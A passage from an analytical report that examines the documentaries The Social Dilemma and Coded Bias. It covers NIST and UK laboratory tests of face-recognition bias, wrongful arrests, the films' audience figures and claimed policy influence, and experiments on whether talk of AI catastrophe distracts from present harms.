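The film's account of radicalisation is the least accurate of the three as a picture of ordinary users. Most people who watch extremist videos sought them out or already shared the resentments behind them. Facebook groups are the exception, because the company's own research supports the film, at least on how people joined them.

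The claim about teenagers is harder to judge. Social media probably does a little harm on average and much more to some girls, which is reason enough to make the products safer before the dispute over national trends is settled. Nobody has properly tested, on anyone Isla's age, whether the recommender system causes the harm or whether it comes from late-night phone use or hurtful comments about appearance.

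## Is face recognition still biased, and would accuracy end the harm?

*Gender Shades* and the audit that followed it tested software that labels faces male or female, so they could not show whether software that identifies people has the same bias. NIST has tested identification software directly, on far more faces. Many products are still much more likely to confuse two African women than two European men, although a few have almost the same error rates for all groups. Better software would narrow that gap, but it would not have prevented all the known wrongful arrests, because most of them also involved a careless investigation.

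### NIST's tests, then and now

For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. They counted false matches, where an algorithm matched pictures of two different people, and false non-matches, or misses, where it failed to match two pictures of the same person.

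False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. In the immigration photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian Americans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged people.

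False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of any group. The software was therefore good at matching two photos of the same Black person, but comparatively bad at telling two Black people apart.

Some algorithms were exceptions. Several from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data matter. NIST could not detect a difference in false matches between groups in search algorithms from six developers, including NEC and Idemia. Large gaps are therefore avoidable, at least with reasonably good photographs. NIST did not test images from surveillance video.

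In newer figures, the gap between demographic groups still varies widely between products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, compares how often searches for people who are not in a database wrongly return someone who is. With one algorithm, this happened about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

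These ratios depend partly on who is in the database, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. NIST's test database held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. If false matches rise in proportion to the size of a woman's own group, adjusting for group size cuts the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. The raw figures would then greatly understate the disparity for West African women.

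*Face Recognition*, a June talk by Grother (2026), shows how large the gap can be when groups are also divided by age. A 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics gave a false match in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons between different Polish men aged 20 to 35, and in about 1 in 72 between different Nigerian women over 65.

### Why the two gaps differ

An algorithm can miss people from every group at nearly the same low rate and still make false matches a hundred times more often for one group than for another, because the two errors have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes misses largely to image quality. Bad lighting or an awkward angle can make two pictures of one person look different, and so can aging. With good photographs, misses are rare for everyone. False matches happen even with perfect photographs because some people look alike, and software trained on too few faces from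 one group may give pairs of strangers from that group higher similarity scores.

A small difference in those scores can produce many more false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold four standard deviations above the average. About 1 pair in 32,000 will cross it. If pairs from another group score one standard deviation higher on average, the threshold is only three standard deviations above their average, and about 1 pair in 740 will cross it, which is 43 times as many. Operators nearly always use one threshold for everybody, since the system usually cannot adjust it for the person in the picture.

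Companies have also had a commercial incentive to reduce misses overall, and Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this was a prime incentive for those entering NIST's tests. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that its software finds the right person more than 99 per cent of the time without telling customers which people it confuses with one another.

### Counting false alerts in a crowd

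In a hypothetical example, a police camera scans 100,000 passers-by, and the software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 of them to somebody on a watchlist, producing 10 false alerts. Five wanted people also walk past, and the camera spots four of them. Officers therefore receive 14 alerts, of which 4, or 29 per cent, are correct.

Now let the false match rate be ten times higher for a group that makes up a fifth of the crowd.

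| Invented crowd | People | False match rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the higher rate | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 80,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 28 |

There are still four correct alerts, but now only one alert in eight is correct. The group with the higher false-alert rate makes up 20 per cent of the crowd but receives 71 per cent of the false alerts.

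Removing the bias would bring the total back to 10 false alerts, which is still more than the four correct ones because so few people in the crowd were wanted. If 500 wanted people had walked past and the same software had flagged 400 of them, about 98 per cent of its alerts would have been correct.

The length of the watchlist matters as well. Grother gives a rule of thumb, which holds for many algorithms while the result is small:

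chance of a false alert per passer-by ≈ people on the watchlist × false match rate per comparison

With a list of 1,000 people, the false alert rate of 1 in 10,000 used above requires a false match rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison. If the police make the list ten times longer without changing the threshold, they will get ten times as many false alerts, so their decision about whom to look for also affects people who are not on the list.

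### Tests of the systems British police use

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, has tested several police systems, including NEC's NeoFace for London's Metropolitan Police (NPL, 2023). With live cameras, a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6, the software found 89 per cent of the listed volunteers who walked past and wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 other people. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often than other groups.

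The results for the Police National Database were worse. In its October 2025 evaluation, the NPL tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, which every British force can use to search custody photographs after a crime. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers, drawn from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 images.

| Group | Searches for someone absent that returned a wrong candidate (threshold 0.8) | Searches for someone present that found them (threshold 0.9) |
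|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software gave a wrong candidate in about a tenth of the searches on Black women and almost none of those on white people. At 0.9 it gave no wrong candidates, but it missed one in six Black men and one in a hundred Asian men. The higher threshold is probably better for innocent people but less useful to the police.

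At a threshold of 0.85, the rate of false candidates was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory did not consider the difference statistically significant. A few hundred volunteers produce hardly any false matches at strict settings, so a finding of "no significant difference" in a test of that size does not rule out a real gap. The same caution applies to the 2023 result at 0.6.

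These searches put people with custody photographs on file at risk, because a false match makes one of them a possible suspect. The NPL also estimated who would be falsely matched if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women made up 1 per cent of arrests in the figures it used, but 9 per cent of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. White men made up 69 per cent of arrests and 29 per cent of the wrong candidates. The real proportions will differ, because the test database held equal numbers from each group and the police database doesn't.

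Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month on some 19 million photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The department emphasised that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every candidate, and that a match is intelligence, not evidence. It had bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to test it early in 2026. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

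The Home Office did not publish the findings until 4 December 2025, although ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, as one of them acknowledged in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the findings only the week before, which it called "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

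Police chiefs had also tried a remedy and dropped it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation with the Guardian, found that they raised the threshold for a match after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained that they were getting fewer suspects, and the chiefs reversed the change.

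Some of the lost matches would have been correct. Even with the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the share of missed people from 1 to 8 per cent, and images from crimes are often much worse. Still, the forces knew how to reduce false matches without buying anything, and decided against it because they would lose too many leads. This weakens the case that better testing alone will cure bias.

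### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In January 2020, the month *Coded Bias* premiered, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for stealing watches from a shop. Investigators had run a face recognition search with a blurry still from a security video. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. He was the first American publicly known to have been wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match, though the same had happened to Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Michael Oliver in Detroit in 2019.

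Yu and Wessler list fourteen people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, a 2026 article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* includes what would be a fifteenth, a Nebraska man arrested after a Kentucky detective allegedly relied on a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. These totals are minimums, because suspects may never learn that police used face recognition to identify them.

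The fourteenth person on the ACLU's list is Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. Somebody there had impersonated bank customers and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national e-mail list, and a recipient ran a face recognition search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the two faces themselves and thought they looked similar. They did not check whether she had been in Maryland, and they did not tell the court about the software when they applied for a warrant. She spent six months in jail in 2021.

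In each case the software supplied the wrong name, so it was part of the cause, but how far it was at fault is less clear. Even a perfectly unbiased algorithm will return innocent people as possible matches if the operator sets no minimum similarity score, as in many investigations. Poor images add to the problem. Grother showed that two different faces can get a high similarity score when one picture is only 32 by 24 pixels.

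People are supposed to catch these errors, but they find it hard. In 2015, David White and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the right person, if present, from eight faces that a passport system had chosen. The volunteers were wrong more than half the time, and passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students. Better software may make the task harder, because a wrong candidate from a large database will look more like the suspect. A witness may well pick that lookalike from a line-up. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

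Police could have caught many of the mistakes without comparing faces. Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in 2023. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. In Parks's case, officers did not wait for the results of DNA and fingerprint tests. These procedural failures are the best-documented part of the record. The software was still partly at fault, because without the false matches police would probably have had no reason to look at these people.

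The role of race is harder to assess. In August 2025, Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* noted that nine of the ten people in the cases publicised by then were Black. Several cases that have emerged since involve white people, including Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon, a Florida man who is suing. The early pattern fits NIST's finding that many algorithms confuse Black faces more often. It would also fit unbiased software if police used it mainly on Black suspects, or searched mugshot databases in which Black people are over-represented. Fifteen cases are too few to separate these explanations, and more than one may be true.

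Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that the force's face recognition searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023. The ACLU's list has no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's. The new rules probably helped, but fewer searches also mean fewer mistakes, so Detroit's record does not show which change mattered more.

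### Repair or prohibition

Companies that sell face recognition say the remaining problems can be fixed. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points to algorithms with undetectable gaps between demographic groups and argues that bias cannot be inherent in the technology if some developers have removed it. The association represents an industry with a financial stake in the argument, but NIST's data supports it on this point. A government that accepts the argument can require tests for each group, strict thresholds and independent evidence before an arrest.

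Police also have better evidence of benefit than they did when Kantayya filmed in London. According to the Metropolitan Police's 2025 annual report on its live cameras, they scanned more than 3 million faces in a year, led to 962 arrests and gave ten false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces. These are the force's own figures, and an arrest is not a conviction. But the results are much better than those of the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, and some of the people arrested were wanted for serious violence.

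Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Whether this suggests bias depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If 40 per cent were, and the software treated everyone alike, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 80 years of such data. If half were, it would occur about once in 18 years. The number of people harmed is small either way, though it would grow if the police put cameras on many more streets.

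Arrest totals do not show how many of these people officers would have caught anyway. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities and reported in 2024 that police use of face recognition was associated with lower homicide rates, but not with a wider racial gap in arrests for violent crime. In 2022, Johnson and others found a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates in cities whose police used the technology. Neither result is decisive, because cities that buy it may differ from others in ways such studies cannot fully correct for.

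More than 20 American jurisdictions have banned their police from using face recognition, and people who want such bans can accept that the software has become more accurate and still object to it. Buolamwini told Amazon that even flawless software could be abused, and recent progress makes her concern more pressing. In 2026 Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among pictures of 12 million other people, and algorithms could find it using a photograph of him in profile taken ten years later. With software that good, a government could follow almost anyone through a city and would face little embarrassment from false alerts. The Metropolitan Police deletes the face data of people who do not match its watchlist, but a later government could change that rule.

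The two camps are often arguing about different uses. Most of the American wrongful arrests came from searches using a still picture after a crime, where strict rules on evidence could prevent much of the harm. The threat to anonymity comes mainly from live cameras that check everyone who passes, and greater accuracy would not reduce it. A legislature could allow the searches under Detroit's rule and still ban the cameras. Alternatively, it could permit the cameras only for short watchlists of dangerous people, but it would then have to stop the lists from growing.

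Supporters of repair should change their minds if wrongful arrests continue where police use an algorithm with small gaps, a strict threshold and a rule like Detroit's. They should also worry if the British inspectorate finds that biased searches led officers to investigate innocent people. Some opponents might accept live cameras if police caught many more violent offenders in randomly chosen places with the cameras than in places without them, and if independent inspectors confirmed that the watchlists stayed short. Error rates are irrelevant to opponents who think nobody should have to be identifiable in public.

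American police could report how many face recognition searches they run and how many lead to the arrest of the wrong person, but no national count exists. Fifteen known mistakes in a million searches would be a very different record from fifteen in ten thousand, and without a count we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

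## Who watched the films, and what changed afterwards

Orlowski and Kantayya both wanted their films to change laws, and people close to *The Social Dilemma* say it did. They base this partly on the size of its audience, for which published figures range from 38 million to 150 million. *Coded Bias* has no published total, and most of the best-known American restrictions on police face recognition came before its general release.

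### From 38 million to 150 million

Netflix (2020) wrote to shareholders on 20 October 2020 that 38 million member households had chosen to watch *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days. This made it the company's second most-watched documentary feature, behind *American Murder: The Family Next Door*, which Netflix expected to reach 52 million. Netflix had about 195 million paid memberships at the time, so roughly one account in five had at least started the film.

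These households may not have watched much of the film. A January letter from Netflix (2020) defines "chose to watch" as playing a title for at least two minutes, which is about 2 per cent of *The Social Dilemma*. Netflix had previously counted only households that watched 70 per cent of a film, which would be 66 minutes of this one. It said the new figures were about 35 per cent higher on average. If that average held for Orlowski's film, about 28 million households watched most of it, but the average covers series as well as films. Engadget's *Netflix changes how it counts viewing popularity, pumps up 'The Witcher'* (2020) also notes that the new measure doesn't show how many people kept watching for more than twenty minutes.

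*The dilemma*, a page on the film's website, reports the 38 million households as 38 million "viewers". A household might be a family of four who watched to the end or one person who stopped during the opening titles, so the number of people who saw the whole film could be higher or lower. Orlowski's production company, Exposure Labs, correctly refers to households in its 2021 annual report, but also calls the film Netflix's sixth most-watched movie of the year. That ranking does not fit Netflix's own numbers, because five other films released that quarter drew more households, as had *Extraction* and *Spenser Confidential* earlier in the year.

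The Center for Humane Technology says *The Social Dilemma* had reached an estimated 100 million-plus viewers in 190 countries as of 2025, but its page about the film doesn't explain the estimate. Netflix operates in about 190 countries, so the country figure probably describes where people could watch. According to Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?* (2026), Harris told the podcast *Talk Easy* in March 2026 that 150 million people had seen the film.

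A total of 100 million would mean 2.6 people for every household in Netflix's first count, and 150 million would mean 3.9. Both are possible, since families watch together and people kept finding the film after its first month. But growth is unlikely to explain the difference between the two totals, because another 50 million complete viewings would take about 78 million hours, which is a lot for a film more than five years old. It is more likely that at least one of the totals is a rough guess. Netflix's *What We Watched* has published viewing hours for every title above 50,000 hours since 2023, so if Harris's figure is right, he could use that data to support it.

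Viewing outside Netflix does not make up the difference. A year after the film's release, Netflix put it on YouTube for free, as SHOOTonline reported. Exposure Labs counted 1.5 million views there in two months and also supported more than 5,000 community screenings in over 130 countries, which would add 150,000 people if 30 came to each. Tens of millions have surely seen at least part of *The Social Dilemma*, an enormous audience for a documentary, but nobody has shown that the number is 100 million.

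### The audience for Coded Bias

*Coded Bias* earned $10,236 at the box office, or about 850 tickets at $12 each. That is a poor measure of its eventual audience, because it opened during the pandemic and most people who have seen it probably did so at home, on PBS or on Netflix, which released it in many countries. Netflix announced no figure for it like the 38 million, and its regular reports of viewing hours begin too late to cover the film's first 21 months on the service.

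Nobody has counted the audience in schools and universities either. Women Make Movies, which licenses documentaries to colleges and libraries, distributes *Coded Bias*. Teachers made half of the requests for community screenings of *The Social Dilemma*, and Exposure Labs cut a 40-minute version for them. A class that watches a film and then argues about it may learn more than a household that has it on in the background, so the smaller audience for *Coded Bias* does not mean that it taught people less.

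*The Social Dilemma* received seven Primetime Emmy nominations and won two, for writing and editing. *Coded Bias* won the best director prize at the Social Impact Media Awards and received a News and Documentary Emmy nomination.

### What viewers did next

The main study of either film's viewers comes from the Norman Lear Center, a research centre at the University of Southern California that studies the effects of entertainment. Exposure Labs worked with it for ten months on a survey of 3,881 people in the United States, and says Netflix had no part in the method or the analysis. Viewers of *The Social Dilemma* were more likely than non-viewers to support regulation and design changes, limit their smartphone use and take civic action. Seventy-one per cent of viewers thought the film had been very or extremely successful at creating a sense of urgency.

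The researchers compared the groups with propensity score matching. They used facts such as age, education and politics to estimate how likely each person was to watch the film, then compared viewers with non-viewers who were about equally likely to have watched it. This is better than comparing all viewers with all non-viewers, but it can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

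An invented example shows how much an unmeasured difference between viewers and non-viewers could matter. Suppose the film has no effect on anybody, and 60 per cent of people who already worry about social media limit their phone use, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Worried people are keener to see the film, so they make up 70 per cent of viewers and 30 per cent of non-viewers. In that case, 48 per cent of viewers would limit their phone use, compared with 32 per cent of non-viewers.

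Viewers who limit their phones: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

Non-viewers who limit their phones: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

The film appears to have raised the share by 16 percentage points even though it had no effect. Matching would remove this gap only if the researchers knew how worried people had been before they watched. Exposure Labs' summary mentions no survey from before the film and does not give the size of the differences between the groups, so the result is hard to use.

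Nine in ten viewers in the survey had taken at least one campaign action afterwards, such as signing a petition, attending an event, hosting a screening or joining a volunteer group, which suggests that they were unusual. If the same share of all viewers had done so, there would have been tens of millions of new activists. By comparison, Exposure Labs says that its main campaign to change people's habits, the Social Media Reboot, had helped 26,000 people.

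A proper test would randomly assign people to watch the film or an unrelated documentary, then check everyone's privacy settings and screen time some months later. It need not be expensive. Computer scientists have run a similar experiment with short videos about targeted advertising on Facebook, randomly assigning 127 people and following them for ten weeks. A comparable trial of *The Social Dilemma* or *Coded Bias* would be far more informative than another survey of people who chose to watch.

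Some viewers told reporters that they were thinking of quitting, but Facebook's user numbers show no mass departure. In the United States and Canada, the number of people who used Facebook daily fell from 196 million in the third quarter of 2020 to 195 million in the fourth, while its worldwide total kept growing. In July, before the Netflix release, Facebook had already predicted a slight decline because lockdowns had temporarily raised use. These figures are too crude to reveal a small effect, and they don't measure time spent on Facebook.

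The film does not seem to have changed how the media usually explain the problem either. Orlowski had put the companies' business model at the centre of his film. A later Lear Center report, described by USC Annenberg, found that news and entertainment often discuss social media's harms but rarely connect them to the companies' business practices, and mostly treat them as a matter of personal responsibility.

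### Credit for the lawsuits

Exposure Labs says its policy team reached more than 200 politicians with screenings and briefings. The effect is easy to trace in one case. Maddie Freeman, a 19-year-old who had lost five friends to suicide, saw *The Social Dilemma* and organised a month without social media at her old high school. The company told her story to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican congresswoman, who included it in her opening remarks at a hearing with the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter in March 2021. McMorris Rodgers told them that their platforms were her "biggest fear as a parent".

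The publicity for the YouTube release included the stronger claim that the film had shaped congressional hearings. But Congress was already interested. Harris had testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 2019 and to a House one in January 2020, months before most people could see the film that made him far better known. He testified again in April 2021 at a Senate hearing on algorithms.

Influence over legislation is harder to find. Exposure Labs says its conversations with the District of Columbia attorney general's office helped inform a bill on algorithmic bias, a subject closer to Kantayya's film than to Orlowski's. The council did not pass the bill that session. The Social Dilemma's website also gathered more signatures than any other source for a campaign against surveillance advertising. Members of Congress introduced a ban in January 2022, but that didn't pass either.

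The Center for Humane Technology says that 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 and "directly cited" *The Social Dilemma* as a catalyst. The number is right, and includes 33 who sued together in federal court and nine who filed in their own courts. The Center does not name an official who cited the film or quote any of the complaints.

In their announcements, the officials cited evidence other than *The Social Dilemma*. When a group of attorneys general opened their joint investigation of Instagram in November 2021, they said it followed reports about Meta's internal research on harm to young people, which The Wall Street Journal had published two months earlier using documents from Frances Haugen. When the states sued in October 2023, they said they had relied on confidential company material and on public sources, including documents released by former employees. Even if a complaint mentions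 *The Social Dilemma*, the film may not have prompted the case. Facebook had responded to the film by saying that its feed teams had no incentive to increase the time people spent, and a state accusing the company of deceiving the public might well want to quote that response.

The leaks were also much more useful to lawyers than Orlowski's film. Most of the insiders in the film had left their companies years before and described intentions and methods in general terms. Haugen's documents recorded what Facebook's researchers had told their managers about teenagers and Instagram, and when. A state needs evidence of that sort to prove that a company knew about a danger and hid it.

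Still, the film may have helped. Exposure Labs lists a screening and conversation with 40 state attorneys general among its work for 2021. That May, 44 attorneys general asked Facebook to abandon its plan for an Instagram for children under 13, so many were worried about the company before Haugen's documents came out. A year of public discussion about *The Social Dilemma* may also have made the leaks a bigger story. That would make the film a contributor, a much smaller role than the Center claims.

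Much the same is true of two other claims. Exposure Labs says that a coalition it joined "resulted in" Facebook's decision to pause Instagram for children. The coalition had campaigned for months, but Facebook announced the pause on 27 September 2021, less than two weeks after the Journal's story about teenage girls. The Center says the film "helped spur" the thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction, the first few of which reached verdicts or settlements in 2026. Matthew Bergman has said that Haugen's disclosures led him to start his law firm, which brought many of the early cases.

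Harris also told *Talk Easy* that the film had contributed to bans on social media for children under 16. Australia's ban, which took effect in December 2025, was the first national one. It began with a proposal by Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, who says he acted after his wife read Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something. *The Social Dilemma* surely introduced some readers to Haidt, but his book was a much more direct cause of the ban.

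When Facebook replied to The Social Dilemma, it cited its use of outside fact-checkers in its defence. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this fact-checking in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead.

The best-documented beneficiary of *The Social Dilemma* is the Center. *Impact Highlights*, a report on the film's first months on Netflix, says that the Center's podcast became Apple's most popular technology podcast and that the film helped the Center obtain new funding. More than 4,000 people attended the Center's online events. The film also gave Harris, its central speaker, a platform from which to campaign about frontier AI. This audience mattered later, when people inside AI labs turned to him to alert the public and a podcast listener helped produce *The AI Doc*.

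### Lending out Coded Bias

Kantayya ran a smaller campaign, built around groups that were already campaigning. She explains in *Beyond Resilience* that her team held a screening and discussion for more than a hundred grassroots organisations, then asked each what it was campaigning for and whether it wanted to show the film. The partners included Amnesty International, Color of Change, Fight for the Future, Mijente and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. Some partners, such as the ACLU and Big Brother Watch, had taken part in making the film.

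Kantayya wanted an answer for audiences who asked what they could do, so the team produced an activist toolkit with help from PBS's *Independent Lens* series. It defines basic terms and lists the partners' campaigns. Kantayya also joined Amnesty in an online event for "Ban the Scan", its campaign against face recognition in New York.

The campaign's own demand was a Universal Declaration of Data Rights as Human Rights. Kantayya had the idea when the Human Rights Watch Film Festival in New York showed her film. She asked British data rights lawyers to help draft it because she thought too few American lawyers worked in the field. Her team began promoting the nine-statement declaration on social media on 17 May 2021, using each statement to draw attention to a different organisation.

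The declaration had gathered over 800 signatures by the time she wrote. That is few for a public petition, though the support of large organisations counts for more than individual names. Kantayya was also planning a screening with Color of Change for the Congressional Black Caucus. She hoped to show the film to every Democrat in Congress and intended to deliver the declaration to Capitol Hill.

The laws these plans were meant to encourage did not follow quickly. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that included rules against discriminatory algorithms, but the full House never voted on it. New York did not ban police face recognition either, and police there wrongfully arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, four years after Amnesty's event with Kantayya.

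The design of Kantayya's campaign makes its influence hard to measure. If a local group shows *Coded Bias* at a meeting and its city later restricts face recognition, the group will have done most of the work, and might have succeeded without the film. Kantayya seems comfortable with that, describing the film as a tool for the organisations "doing the real work". She claims much less for it than Harris and the Center claim for *The Social Dilemma*.

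### The bans came first

Cities began to ban face recognition well before *Coded Bias* existed as a finished film.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco's supervisors vote to ban its use by city departments, including the police |
| June to October 2019 | Somerville (Massachusetts), Oakland and Berkeley pass bans |
| January 2020 | California begins a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras; *Coded Bias* premieres at Sundance |
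| 8 June 2020 | IBM says it no longer offers general-purpose face recognition |
| 10 June 2020 | Amazon pauses police use of Rekognition for a year |
| 11 June 2020 | Microsoft says it will not sell face recognition to American police until a national law governs it |
| 24 June 2020 | Boston's council votes for a ban |
| 9 September 2020 | Portland (Oregon) bans use by the city and by private businesses in public places |
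| 18 November 2020 | *Coded Bias* opens across North America |
| December 2020 | New Orleans passes a ban |
| February 2021 | Minneapolis passes a ban |
| March and April 2021 | PBS broadcasts *Coded Bias*, and Netflix adds it |
| May 2021 | Amazon extends its pause indefinitely |
| June 2021 | Maine passes strict statewide limits |

Hardly anyone outside film festivals had seen *Coded Bias* when the three companies pulled back from facial recognition in June 2020. The protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May were almost certainly the immediate cause. All three announcements came 14 to 17 days after his death, and IBM announced its decision in a letter to Congress about racial justice.

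Buolamwini's research still deserves part of the credit. Amazon had defended its sales to police for more than a year after her audit with Raji, while researchers and civil rights groups pressed it to stop. The audits and campaigns had already given people a specific complaint about those sales, and the protests made continuing them much more embarrassing. Kantayya's film recorded that movement as it was starting to win.

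The dates make it unlikely that the film played a large role in the later bans, though it could have had some influence. New Orleans had been considering its ordinance since the summer of 2020. The European Commission proposed its AI Act, with limits on police use of live face recognition, on 21 April 2021, 16 days after *Coded Bias* reached Netflix. By then, the Commission had been consulting on AI rules for more than a year. The Act's ban on live use in public places, which has exceptions for serious crimes and missing people, has applied since February 2025.

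Several of the American restrictions have since weakened or disappeared. In 2023 IBM won a contract to develop a biometric system for the British Home Office that includes face matching, and argued that the system was not the general-purpose technology it had given up. The US Justice Department disclosed in early 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition, though Amazon said its pause on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations remained in place. Microsoft tightened its rules that year, barring American police from doing face recognition with a service that provides OpenAI's models.

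California let its ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023. From July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval before using facial recognition, but a year later it began allowing them to use approved software. The software must find the right person at least 98 per cent of the time in a relevant NIST test, and its performance may vary only slightly between demographic groups. The 98 per cent requirement limits how often the software misses a match, but not how often it makes a false one.

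San Francisco kept its ban, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies to run face recognition searches for them at least five times. New Orleans changed its law in July 2022 to allow searches in cases of violent crime. In May 2025 the Post revealed that police there had gone much further and, for about two years, had received live alerts on their phones whenever a privately run camera network matched a face to a watchlist.

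## Does concern about future catastrophe crowd out concern about present harm?

Critics such as Gebru and Buolamwini think that talk of AI catastrophe takes attention and money from people whom AI is already hurting. This causal claim is hard to check because both subjects became prominent at about the same time. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. If this is right, talking less about catastrophe would not make people pay more attention to present harms such as those from face recognition.

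The best evidence comes from experiments on public opinion, which find that concern about future catastrophe does little or nothing to reduce concern about present harm. There is much less evidence about newsrooms, funders and legislatures, even though attention and money are scarcest there.

### What the public worries about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that two political scientists in Zurich ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real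 headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it slightly. People in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, regardless of what they had read.

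One result does suggest crowding out. In the second study, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with a fall much bigger than 0.2 points. Reading about catastrophe may still distract people slightly from present harms, but a large effect looks unlikely, at least in the few minutes after someone reads the news.

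However, a few minutes is short compared with a campaign that can last for years. Participants could also rate their concern about both bias and extinction at nine out of ten. The first two studies did force a choice by asking people to rank outcomes, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. Above all, participants did not have to divide a budget or choose stories for a front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes made a similarly limited claim to the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

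Polls show that many Americans now worry about both future catastrophe and present harm. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More were worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll from the next month in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

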